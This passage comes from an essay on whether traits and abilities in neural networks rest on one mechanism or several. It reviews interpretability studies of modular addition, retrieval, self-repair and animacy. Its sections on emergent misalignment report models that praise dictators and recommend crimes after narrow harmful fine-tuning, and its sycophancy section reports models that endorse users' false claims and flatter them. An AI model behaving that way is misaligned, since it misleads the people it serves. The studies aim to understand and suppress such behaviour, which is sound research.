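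A network that adds modulo 59 cannot use the theorem exactly, because 59 is prime and cannot be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues found that it does something similar. Each neuron in the first layer responds to the inputs as a wave of a particular frequency, so it is active only for a group of answers near one another on the circle for that frequency. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer is the one the groups share. The researchers found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as expected from their theory.

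This is good evidence that the networks share an algorithm, but it doesn't show that they share a mechanism. McCracken and colleagues describe the clock and the pizza as different realisations of one template, and compare them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The clock and the pizza would still be two mechanisms at the level of the operations that Zhong and colleagues described.

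Later in 2025, several of the same researchers went further, arguing in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the clock does not occur in practice. In a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, they studied all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs. Plotted in those dimensions, the pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, as they should in a pizza, rather than lying on the rim as they would in a clock.

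They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most strongly. The distributions of these pairs were 0.02 apart for the two kinds of transformer, on a measure where 0 means identical, but each was about 0.1 from the distribution for a simpler network without attention. They also proved that if the neurons respond to a sum of two simple waves, one for each input, and treat the inputs symmetrically, the first layer can form a pizza disc or a doughnut shape but not a clock.

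This is a serious challenge to the best-known example of distinct realisation in neural networks, especially since it uses the original networks. The ordinary and fixed transformers still differ in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between the numbers. But if both use the pizza procedure, that may be a difference of degree rather than of mechanism.

The doughnut may be a better example of a second mechanism. It appears in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding their encodings together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count it as the same kind of structure as the disc because flattening it in a certain way gives the disc, but flattening loses information. The disc gives a weak signal for numbers that are far apart, whereas the doughnut responds about equally to all pairs. That difference affects how the network adds, so the doughnut may well count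 as a second mechanism by the corkscrew criterion.

The clock and the pizza also show that whether two networks count as using different mechanisms depends heavily on how researchers describe each mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test that avoids this problem. It uses the similarity of two networks' internal representations to estimate whether they share an interpretation, without anyone having to write that interpretation down first. The paper counts two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

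### A trait that many kinds of training produce

Adding numbers is an ability and not much like a character trait. A closer comparison is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked about unrelated subjects. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

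Other researchers have produced the same trait by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models develop similar directions for misalignment in their activations, even though the training examples have so little in common. They could also use these directions to suppress misalignment across models.

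Two models can share a direction without sharing a mechanism, because different components can write along it in each model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, therefore looked for the components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the medical, financial and sports advice. On 168 questions outside these subjects, the three models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time.

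For each model, Haseeb and Tahir found a misalignment direction by comparing its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then ranked 368 attention heads by copying each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measuring how far this moved the original model's activations in that direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the top fives had been drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been less than one in a thousand.

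To test whether the heads affect behaviour, they replaced the outputs of each model's own top five heads with the outputs those heads would have produced in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table shows how often each model's answers were misaligned.

| Fine-tuned on | No heads reverted | Top five reverted | Random five reverted |
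|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, so damage alone does not explain the drop. But each rate comes from only nine questions, with sixteen answers to each, and the size of the fall for the medical model is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6 to 27 percentage points. That model also kept more than half of its misalignment, while the other two kept about a quarter. The remaining misalignment could come from weaker parts of the same mechanism or from a different one.

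Heads in the same place could still do different things in different models. Haseeb and Tahir tested this by moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. They compared the effect of the transplanted outputs with that of the receiving model's own outputs on how much the model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one. A score of 1 means the two effects were equally large. The averages ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model.

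The heads are therefore at least partly interchangeable, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than their location alone. By the corkscrew criterion, the remaining differences look more like handles of different lengths than different ways of pulling a cork. The transplant evidence has two weaknesses. The medical model wrote all the fixed answers, which may have favoured its own way of responding, and nobody has tested whether transplanted heads have the same effect when a model writes its own answers. Haseeb and Tahir also point out that a head's output may change because of changes earlier in the network, so the experiment does not locate the responsible weights.

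### A structure that was already there

The fine-tuned models may agree because they all use something the original model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on the 14-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Only the prompts differed, so the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. Together they form a subspace, which is the set of all directions that can be made by combining them.

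The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by less than 0.001. The shared part also differed from writing style, since about 82% of it lay outside a subspace that Nadaf built from contrasts in style.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers, whereas 27.7% of answers were misaligned without the intervention and 27.5% were when Nadaf removed a random subspace instead. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the original model without fine-tuning it. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4% at the highest strength that left the answers coherent. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

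The second result shows that activity along these directions can be enough to produce misalignment. The first result is harder to interpret, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. If a model hasn't learned to give reckless advice on one subject, it can't generalise that behaviour to others. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, not just a mechanism for misalignment.

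A third experiment suggests that there may be more than one route to misalignment. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about 36%. The experiment cannot show whether the rest persisted because other parts of the network can also produce it or because removing the directions at that stage is too weak an intervention.

### Does the basis change after an edit?

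If researchers removed one basis of a trait and the trait returned on a different basis, that would be variable realisation, as with the vial whose first poison decays into a second. In experiments that look relevant, Nadaf edited the weights of a fine-tuned model so that no matrix could write to the residual stream along the persona directions, which Nadaf calls the carrier. The edited model began to show misalignment at the same injected dose as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the carrier again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

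Nadaf says the carrier re-formed, but it may simply have survived the edit. The procedure as described goes straight from the edit to the test, with no further training in which anything could re-form. Even before the edit, the part of the weights that Nadaf changed had little to do with the misalignment. Its overlap with the misalignment direction was about what would be expected by chance, and in a related experiment the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The activations had shown where misalignment was visible without identifying the weights responsible for it.

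A carrier that comes back in the same place is the opposite of what variable realisation requires. Levin (2016), in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, describes a similar case that Polger and Shapiro discuss. Experimenters rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, but they saw well only to the extent that the cells there had rearranged themselves to resemble those of the normal visual area. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the two bases for vision were not so different. Levin asks whether a similar arrangement of cells is enough to make them the same, which is hard to settle with ferrets. With networks, researchers can at least swap the two structures and see whether each does the other's job, as Haseeb and Tahir did with attention heads.

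Two other studies that Nadaf cites come closer to a change of basis. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during fine-tuning for moving along the direction of an unwanted trait, and the trait developed along other directions instead. Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu (2026) penalised activity in features linked to misalignment, and the misalignment returned during a second pass through the training data. If the new directions belong to a different mechanism, the first study shows that one starting model can acquire a trait on either of two bases, depending on its training. That would be distinct realisation in two possible versions of a model. Neither study shows variable realisation, in which a single model keeps the trait while its basis changes.

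### Copies of one parent

Haseeb and Tahir made all their models from one parent using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few extra matrices. The same is true of the fine-tuned models in Nadaf's study. If the parent already contains a structure for representing reckless speakers, every copy inherits it, and separate fine-tunes very likely use it. Studies of fine-tuned copies therefore cannot show whether two networks trained separately from the start would develop the same mechanism for a trait.

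Both studies also use only Qwen2.5 models. Nadaf cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which removing persona directions also worked at two other model sizes, but those were Qwen2.5 models too. Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein, whom Nadaf also cites, report that emergent misalignment largely fails to appear in other openly available models, which makes a wider comparison difficult. Such a comparison would also need a different method. When two networks are copies of one parent, the fourth head in layer 21 started out the same in both and changed only through later training. Researchers comparing separately trained networks would have to match heads by what they do, because heads with the same number have nothing special in common.

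The modular addition networks were trained separately, and they are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. For traits, the closest available comparison is between Gemma and Llama. Baez and colleagues found that the two models differed in how separate their two kinds of sycophancy were.

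## Does one network use several mechanisms for one simple ability?

The best evidence on whether a single network has several mechanisms for the same thing comes from simple abilities, such as recalling a fact or finding a word in a list. Comparing Gemma with Llama cannot answer that question. Simple abilities are not character traits, but researchers know the right answer and can build inputs on which rival mechanisms would produce different outputs.

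### Finding what Tim loves

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a model mixes three ways of finding "tea" in the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The positional mechanism tracks the number of the clause, the lexical mechanism looks up what goes with Tim, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the word "tea". Most researchers had thought that models use only position, which works well for two or three clauses.

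A pointer to the answer is useful because these models process text only from left to right. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" When the model processes "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so it cannot store "tea" alongside "Tim" for a later lookup. A pointer gives it another way to find the name.

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers copied the model's state from a second text, in which Ann loved pie, into its run on the original, so that position led to "jam", the name to "ale" and the pointer to "pie". But copying the finished answer would also produce "pie", so they changed the second text to say that Ann loved cod, which nobody loves in the original. Copying the state at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the model apparently had a pointer that matched nothing in the original text, and by the next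 layer it had fetched the word itself.

The main experiments used lists of twenty clauses with three items each. In a small Gemma model, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Many other answers there came from neighbouring clauses. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism for the first item in a clause, on the lexical mechanism for the last, and on both for the middle one. The researchers found similar mixtures in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

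### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score that the model gives to the candidate answer in each clause *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve centred on *i*_P, so neighbouring clauses also get some of the score. Its width σ depends on *i*_P and is greatest around the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add weight to only one clause, and the amount depends on that clause's position.

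In the example with four clauses, "jam" gets the peak of the curve. "Ale" gets the lexical weight and a share of the curve, "pie" gets the reflexive weight and an equal share, and "tea" gets only a small share of the curve. A standard function then turns these scores into probabilities.

For twenty clauses, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. The team averaged the model's output for each of the 8,000 combinations of *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R, fitted the formula to 70% of them and tested it on other combinations. They scored how closely the predicted probabilities matched the actual ones, with 1 meaning identical. The full formula averaged 0.95. A formula that put all the probability on the clause in position *i*_P averaged 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every clause the same probability.

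| Terms in the formula | Question about first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical term only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive term only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Position matters more than the comparison between 0.95 and 0.44 suggests. The positional curve alone averages about 0.76, so more than half of the improvement comes from allowing position to be imprecise. The table still supports the other two mechanisms, because removing the lexical term lowers the score by 0.19 for the last item but only 0.01 for the first, while removing the reflexive term does roughly the reverse.

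These ablations remove terms from a formula rather than parts of a network, so they show that a good description needs three terms, but not that the mechanisms use different weights. The formula also adds the terms, although the researchers saw some interaction between the mechanisms. For instance, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one.

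Some evidence suggests that the mechanisms can fail separately. When the team put filler sentences between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one gained a little. So filler seems to mask the lexical mechanism more than the positional one, much as Jones's resistance masks only one of the two poisons.

Retrieval looks like disjunctive realisation if we compare questions about the first item with questions about the last, since the model relies on different mechanisms for them. In the middle of a list it looks more like partial plural realisation, because position narrows the search to a group of nearby clauses and another mechanism selects one of them. It is less clear whether any mechanism would be enough alone. All three point to the same answer on an ordinary text, and the main experiments make them point to different answers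 instead of removing two and testing the third.

### Choosing a pronoun

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used a similar formula for a task where the mechanisms often disagree. In one text, a technician thinks "they" have been having a bad day, and a customer feels energetic because "she" has slept well. The model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. Group binding, which ties the technician to the pronoun the text used for them, gives "they". Recency gives "she", and the stereotype of a technician gives "he".

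Across ten models, the formula with all three mechanisms scored between 0.92 and 0.995. Removing group binding changed the score by at most 0.024, and raised it by 0.022 in one model. Removing both recency and stereotype lowered the score in nearly every model, in one case from 0.92 to 0.70. Trinley and colleagues conclude that most models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

The case for three mechanisms is weaker here than for retrieval. Because there are only three pronouns to choose from, even a formula with one term does well. Group binding alone scored 0.70 to 0.98, recency alone 0.86 to 0.99, and stereotype alone 0.87 to 0.99. An extra term should not make the formula worse, because the fit can set its weight to zero. The rise of 0.022 therefore suggests that differences of this size may come from the fitting. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some other single mechanism might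 explain the answers equally well.

Their experiments on attention heads are more informative. They looked for heads that copy a person together with a pronoun, and for heads that copy whichever pronoun came last. Removing 11 heads of the first kind from a model with a billion parameters cut its accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In a Qwen model, removing just one head of the second kind raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, as expected if the two kinds compete. These tests used only 50 examples each. Group binding and stereotype both seem to rely on the first kind of head, so there may be two mechanisms at the level of heads instead of three.

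How we classify this case depends on which disposition we mean. Group binding is a basis for the ability to choose the correct pronoun, and recency and stereotype mask that ability whenever they favour another pronoun. The tendency to choose a wrong pronoun looks disjunctively realised, since recency would explain why a model calls the technician "she" and stereotype would explain why it says "he".

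### Two routes to a fact

To recall a fact that changes over time, a model has to use the date as well as the subject. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examined how the year affects the answer in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". It found two routes. In one, the model combines the year with its representation of Ronaldo, and attention heads then read the result. In the other, information about the year goes directly to the last word of the prompt, where MLP layers turn it into a preference for a club.

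The researchers blocked attention to the year everywhere except along one route or both, then measured how far the correct answer led the answer for another year. Each route increased the lead on its own. In three models, the sum of these two increases was within 5% of the increase with both routes open, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. Together, the routes provided 69% to 90% of the year's total effect, so some information also travelled another way.

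The balance between the routes depended on the kind of fact. The route through the subject provided 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political and other offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. The four models largely favoured the same route for the same questions. They used both routes for most questions, in differing degrees, so this is not a clean case of disjunctive realisation.

Contributions that add up raise the same problem as the cloth that holds water in two ways. If the ability is to produce the usual lead, each route only partly realises it. If the ability is only to put the correct club first, either route alone might be enough for some questions. Niwa and colleagues report that each route alone usually helps, but we can't infer from this how often it would be enough.

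In a related test, they copied the direct route's signal from a run with one year into a second run with a different year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the runs. For example, if Real Madrid's lead over Juventus is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second, recovering 49% of the difference moves the second run's lead from −4 to about −0.1, which is not quite enough to change the answer. But the test was demanding, because the route through the subject still carried the second run's year.

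Niwa and colleagues use "route" to mean a path that information takes, not a separate set of components, so both routes may depend on some of the same weights later in the network. The route through the subject works only if the year comes before the name, as it does in all their prompts.

### Alternative paths through the layers

Some facts may have alternative mechanisms that the model doesn't normally need. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that a model needs to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the representation of Merkel through a few chosen layers and gave the other layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", those layers were enough.

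For 80% of 2,000 facts in a Llama model and 83% in a Qwen model, they found a different set of layers that was also enough. The alternative paths were longer and ended much later. In Llama, the main path ended on average between the fourth and fifth layers, and the alternative ended around the fourteenth.

This suggests whole plural realisation but doesn't establish it. The two paths may be variants of one mechanism, since they need to differ only in some layers, and in about a third of cases the researchers could combine the start of one with the end of the other. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a model uses the later layers this way when nobody intervenes.

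That second uncertainty affects whether the alternative path counts as a basis. Prior and colleagues' definition requires a basis to be causally operative. A path that works only when researchers force the model to use it shows what the weights could do, but it may not help produce the ordinary answer.

### Doing a sum

In arithmetic, several mechanisms may each supply part of the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models compute the digits of a result in parallel, with a separate set of MLP neurons for each position. A model with only the neurons for the tens could not give the whole answer to 47 + 25, so this would be partial plural realisation. The paper also cites work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which found one pathway for a sum's rough size and another for its last digit. If the first pathway put the sum between 68 and 77 and the second gave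 a last digit of 2, the answer would have to be 72.

Nikankin and colleagues instead describe arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists some of these heuristics. One neuron may respond when the result lies in a certain range, another when it leaves a certain remainder, and another when the two numbers are identical. Removing the arithmetic neurons together badly damages arithmetic but affects many other abilities much less. This shows that arithmetic depends on these neurons as a set, but not whether a smaller group would be enough.

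A bag of heuristics would combine two kinds of plural realisation. Several heuristics usually contribute to each answer, which is partial realisation, but the set can differ from one problem to the next. The neuron for identical numbers can help with 6 + 6 but not with 6 + 7, which at least approaches disjunctive realisation. Researchers still disagree about how much models use heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts that view with evidence for more systematic procedures, such as carrying digits from one column to the next.

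### Two ways of asking

A model can learn what task to do from an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", or from examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". It can use many of the same attention heads for both, even though the prompts look different. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. For capital cities, the words include "cities" and "towns". In one Llama model, an average of 73% of these heads appeared with both kinds of prompt.

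The researchers took the heads' average output on prompts with either instructions or examples and added it to a prompt that had neither. The effects were similar for both kinds, which suggests that the heads do the same job in both cases. But the added output restored between 10% and 90% of performance across the 17 tasks. Earlier studies had found another way of representing tasks that uses mostly different heads for instructions and examples. The model may therefore have one shared mechanism for recognising the task and others that depend on the kind of prompt. That would be partly disjunctive realisation, although nobody seems to have tested how much of the remaining performance the other mechanisms explain.

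### Do spare mechanisms take over?

If an ability survives the removal of a mechanism, another mechanism may have taken over. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John" to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the name to the output. When the researchers removed them, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did more of the copying.

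In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. Researchers now use the term "self-repair" for the partial survival of a behaviour after ablation. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that part of it comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and can make the remaining contributions larger when one is removed. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally work against an earlier head and do so less after its removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

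In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads contribute in GPT-2. The score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than that for "John". After they removed the three name movers, the difference was still 2.29, and the direct contribution of eight backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

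The team tested whether the backups' increased output helps maintain the lead by removing the name movers again while holding the backups at their original output. The lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the lead that remained after the first removal.

Gong and colleagues also proposed a way to find unidentified backups. They measure how much damage removing each head does, first in the intact model and then after removing the main mechanism, and rank the heads by the increase. In GPT-2, this ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best standard measure they tried on the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular name movers rather than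 to damage in general.

The method does less well elsewhere. In 11 of 12 further cases in GPT-2, its ranking partly agreed with a direct measure of which heads carry out the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It also found useful sets of heads in eight other models, though in three of these a simpler way of choosing heads did at least as well.

The eight backups are not clearly a different kind of mechanism, because they copy names to the output, as the name movers do. They already contribute a little in the intact model, so redundancy seems the best description. If they did nothing until the name movers were ablated, the ability would have one basis before the ablation and another after it, which would be variable realisation.

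### Counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent self-repair happens without any other component taking over. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one detail, such as the right or wrong capital of a country. They identified a core of one or two neurons in each model. Reversing the core's signal reduced the model's total preference for the right verdicts by 53% to 57%.

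They then varied the core's signal gradually instead of just removing it. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false statements, and λ = −1 is the value for the opposite statement. For each later component *r*, they measured its contribution to the right verdict, which fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

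The first term does not depend on the core, and γ gives the strength of the component's response to the core. If γ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, it is a counterweight. Suppose a component's own contribution is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the intact model it contributes −1, so it works against the right verdict. It contributes 0.5 when the core is neutral and 2 when the core points the wrong way. The same linear relation gives all three values, although after an ablation the component may look like a backup that has switched on.

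Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly failed the statistical test. The researchers fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at the values halfway between, where the typical error was 9% of the range of a component's response. Slopes tended to be steeper where a component's input weights were better aligned with the core's output, so the weights give some indication of how strongly a component will respond.

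The scale also explains why different ablations give different results. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is past the value for the false statement. This pushes the model towards the wrong verdict instead of just removing the evidence for the right one. Components that respond to the core will then seem to compensate more than they would if the evidence were only removed.

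The evidence for the straight line is good, but it covers only a single choice between true and false. The response levels off beyond λ = −1, and another smooth curve might fit the values in between equally well. Ahmad and colleagues also selected components whose output was related to words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components.

If they are right, an ability's survival after ablation is weaker evidence of a second mechanism than it seems. Suppose a car has one engine and a brake that presses in proportion to the engine's pull. When the engine loses power, the brake eases too, so the car slows less than expected even though it has no second engine. The part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core is better evidence of a second mechanism.

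The core is not the only basis for the verdicts, because the models kept nearly half of their total preference for the right verdicts even when the core's signal pointed the wrong way. Some of this must come from counterweights opposing the reversed signal, and the rest from other components. The experiment does not show whether these other components form one mechanism or several, or whether they could produce the right verdicts without the core.

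The two accounts of GPT-2 are also more compatible than they appear. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of the heads that Wang and colleagues described, and seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. A head with a negative slope can still help in the intact model if its own contribution is large enough, and it would then help more when the name movers fail. This fits the results of Gong and colleagues, in which the backups responded more strongly as more name movers were removed. However, removing three heads gives too few steps to distinguish a straight line from a curve.

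### An ability without a compact backup

Some abilities do not seem to have a backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models distinguish people from things when they complete a sentence. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They looked for circuits in GPT-2 and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One model needed fewer than 2% of its connections to reproduce 85% of the difference between such sentences, and the others needed 7% to 13%.

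Each circuit had 20 crucial connections. Removing them left less than 6% of the difference, whereas removing any of the other sets of 20 that the researchers tried left at least 58%. When they removed the 20 crucial connections and searched the rest of the model for a new circuit, the best one recovered less than 6%. When they removed the whole original circuit, no new one recovered as much as 0.1%.

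This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that could do the task alone, but Punzo and colleagues point out that it does not rule out a backup spread over many more connections. The network may also use several mechanisms that share an early step. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, where information about the verb is already available. If two later mechanisms both depended on this connection, removing it would disable both, and a new search would find neither.

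Animacy may also rest on different mechanisms in different contexts. On sentences from another dataset, with names instead of common nouns as answers, the full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, but the original circuits were right only 5% to 52% of the time. When the researchers kept the original sentence pattern and searched for new circuits using names, the new and old circuits shared roughly 40% to 70% of the connections that appeared in either. Circuits from repeated searches on the original task shared at least 80%. The differences between the name and noun circuits are therefore larger than variation between searches would explain, unlike those between the Pythia circuits for copying rare and common words. The models seem to use partly different connections for names and common nouns, though nobody has shown that either set can fail while the other still works.

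## Do sycophancy and refusal each rest on one mechanism?

Sycophancy and refusal are broader than the ability to find a word in a list, because both can appear in conversations on almost any subject. Refusal is a model's tendency to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers at first looked for a single direction behind each trait. Later studies have divided both traits into parts, but these parts could just as easily be two traits that share a name, or two steps of one mechanism, as two mechanisms for the same trait.

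### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim although it can give the right answer. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, it shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

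The team built nine sets of examples from arithmetic and simple facts, and independently varied whether the claim was true and whether there was praise. To rule out ignorance, they kept only questions that the model could answer without a suggested answer. It had to be right in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assign the right answer about 2.7 times the probability of any other. They also introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that praise for subtracting 12 from 18 would be undeserved.

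For each behaviour and each layer, they calculated a direction by taking the average activation on examples of that behaviour and subtracting the average on all the other examples. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both, with a cosine below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

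Steering was also selective. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 17 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the praise direction changed praise by 39 points and another behaviour by 8. The effects were much smaller on harder questions about popular misconceptions, such as the claim that a secret military base lies under Denver airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Strong steering lowered this to 45.3% in one direction and raised it to 52.7% in the other.

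The experiment convincingly separates praise from agreement, but these probably belong to two dispositions. Praising someone and endorsing a claim are different manifestations, so they belong to different dispositions on both Vetter's conception and the standard one. It is unsurprising for different dispositions to have different bases, as a glass's fragility and transparency can. One could still treat sycophancy as a single multi-track disposition that manifests in both responses. The experiment would then show that it has two bases, but only because we chose to group the two responses together.

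### One signal for agreement or two?

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents agreement with a false claim separately from agreement with a true one. If so, sycophancy is not just ordinary agreement that happens too often. The difference seems more important because the two kinds of agreement look the same in the model's behavior.

The same numbers could come from a single signal for agreement together with a signal for whether the answer is true. Suppose that agreeing shifts the activations by *a*, and that giving a true answer shifts them by *t*, with *a* and *t* perpendicular. Suppose also that the examples fall equally into four groups: agreement with a false claim (a shift of *a*), agreement with a true claim (*a* + *t*), disagreement with a true answer (*t*) and disagreement with a false answer (no shift). Subtracting the average of the other three groups gives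 the directions

$$d_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a - t), \qquad d_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a + t)$$

and the cosine between them is

$$\cos(d_{\text{syc}}, d_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{|a|^2 - |t|^2}{|a|^2 + |t|^2}$$

The cosine is 0.99 if *t* is 7% as long as *a*, and 0.07 if it is 93% as long. A signal for truth that grew stronger from layer to layer, as the model computed whether the answer was right, would therefore produce the measured cosines even if agreement had one direction throughout.

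Selective steering also fits this explanation. Adding *a* − *t* pushes the model towards agreeing and away from the true answer. Both pushes favour agreement when the user's claim is false, but they oppose each other when it is true, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Steering stayed selective even after the team removed the directions for the other behaviours. This result is also compatible with the explanation, because *a* − *t* and *a* + *t* are perpendicular when the two signals are equally strong.

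Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty as an open question. One could test it by checking whether the direction for sycophantic agreement also makes a model give false answers when the user has made no claim. If it does, the direction is at least partly about falsehood.

The choice of questions is another limitation. Without steering, the model was almost never sycophantic on the questions that passed the filter. Producing sycophancy on those questions by steering is weak evidence about what causes the sycophancy that users ordinarily encounter.

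### Facts and opinions

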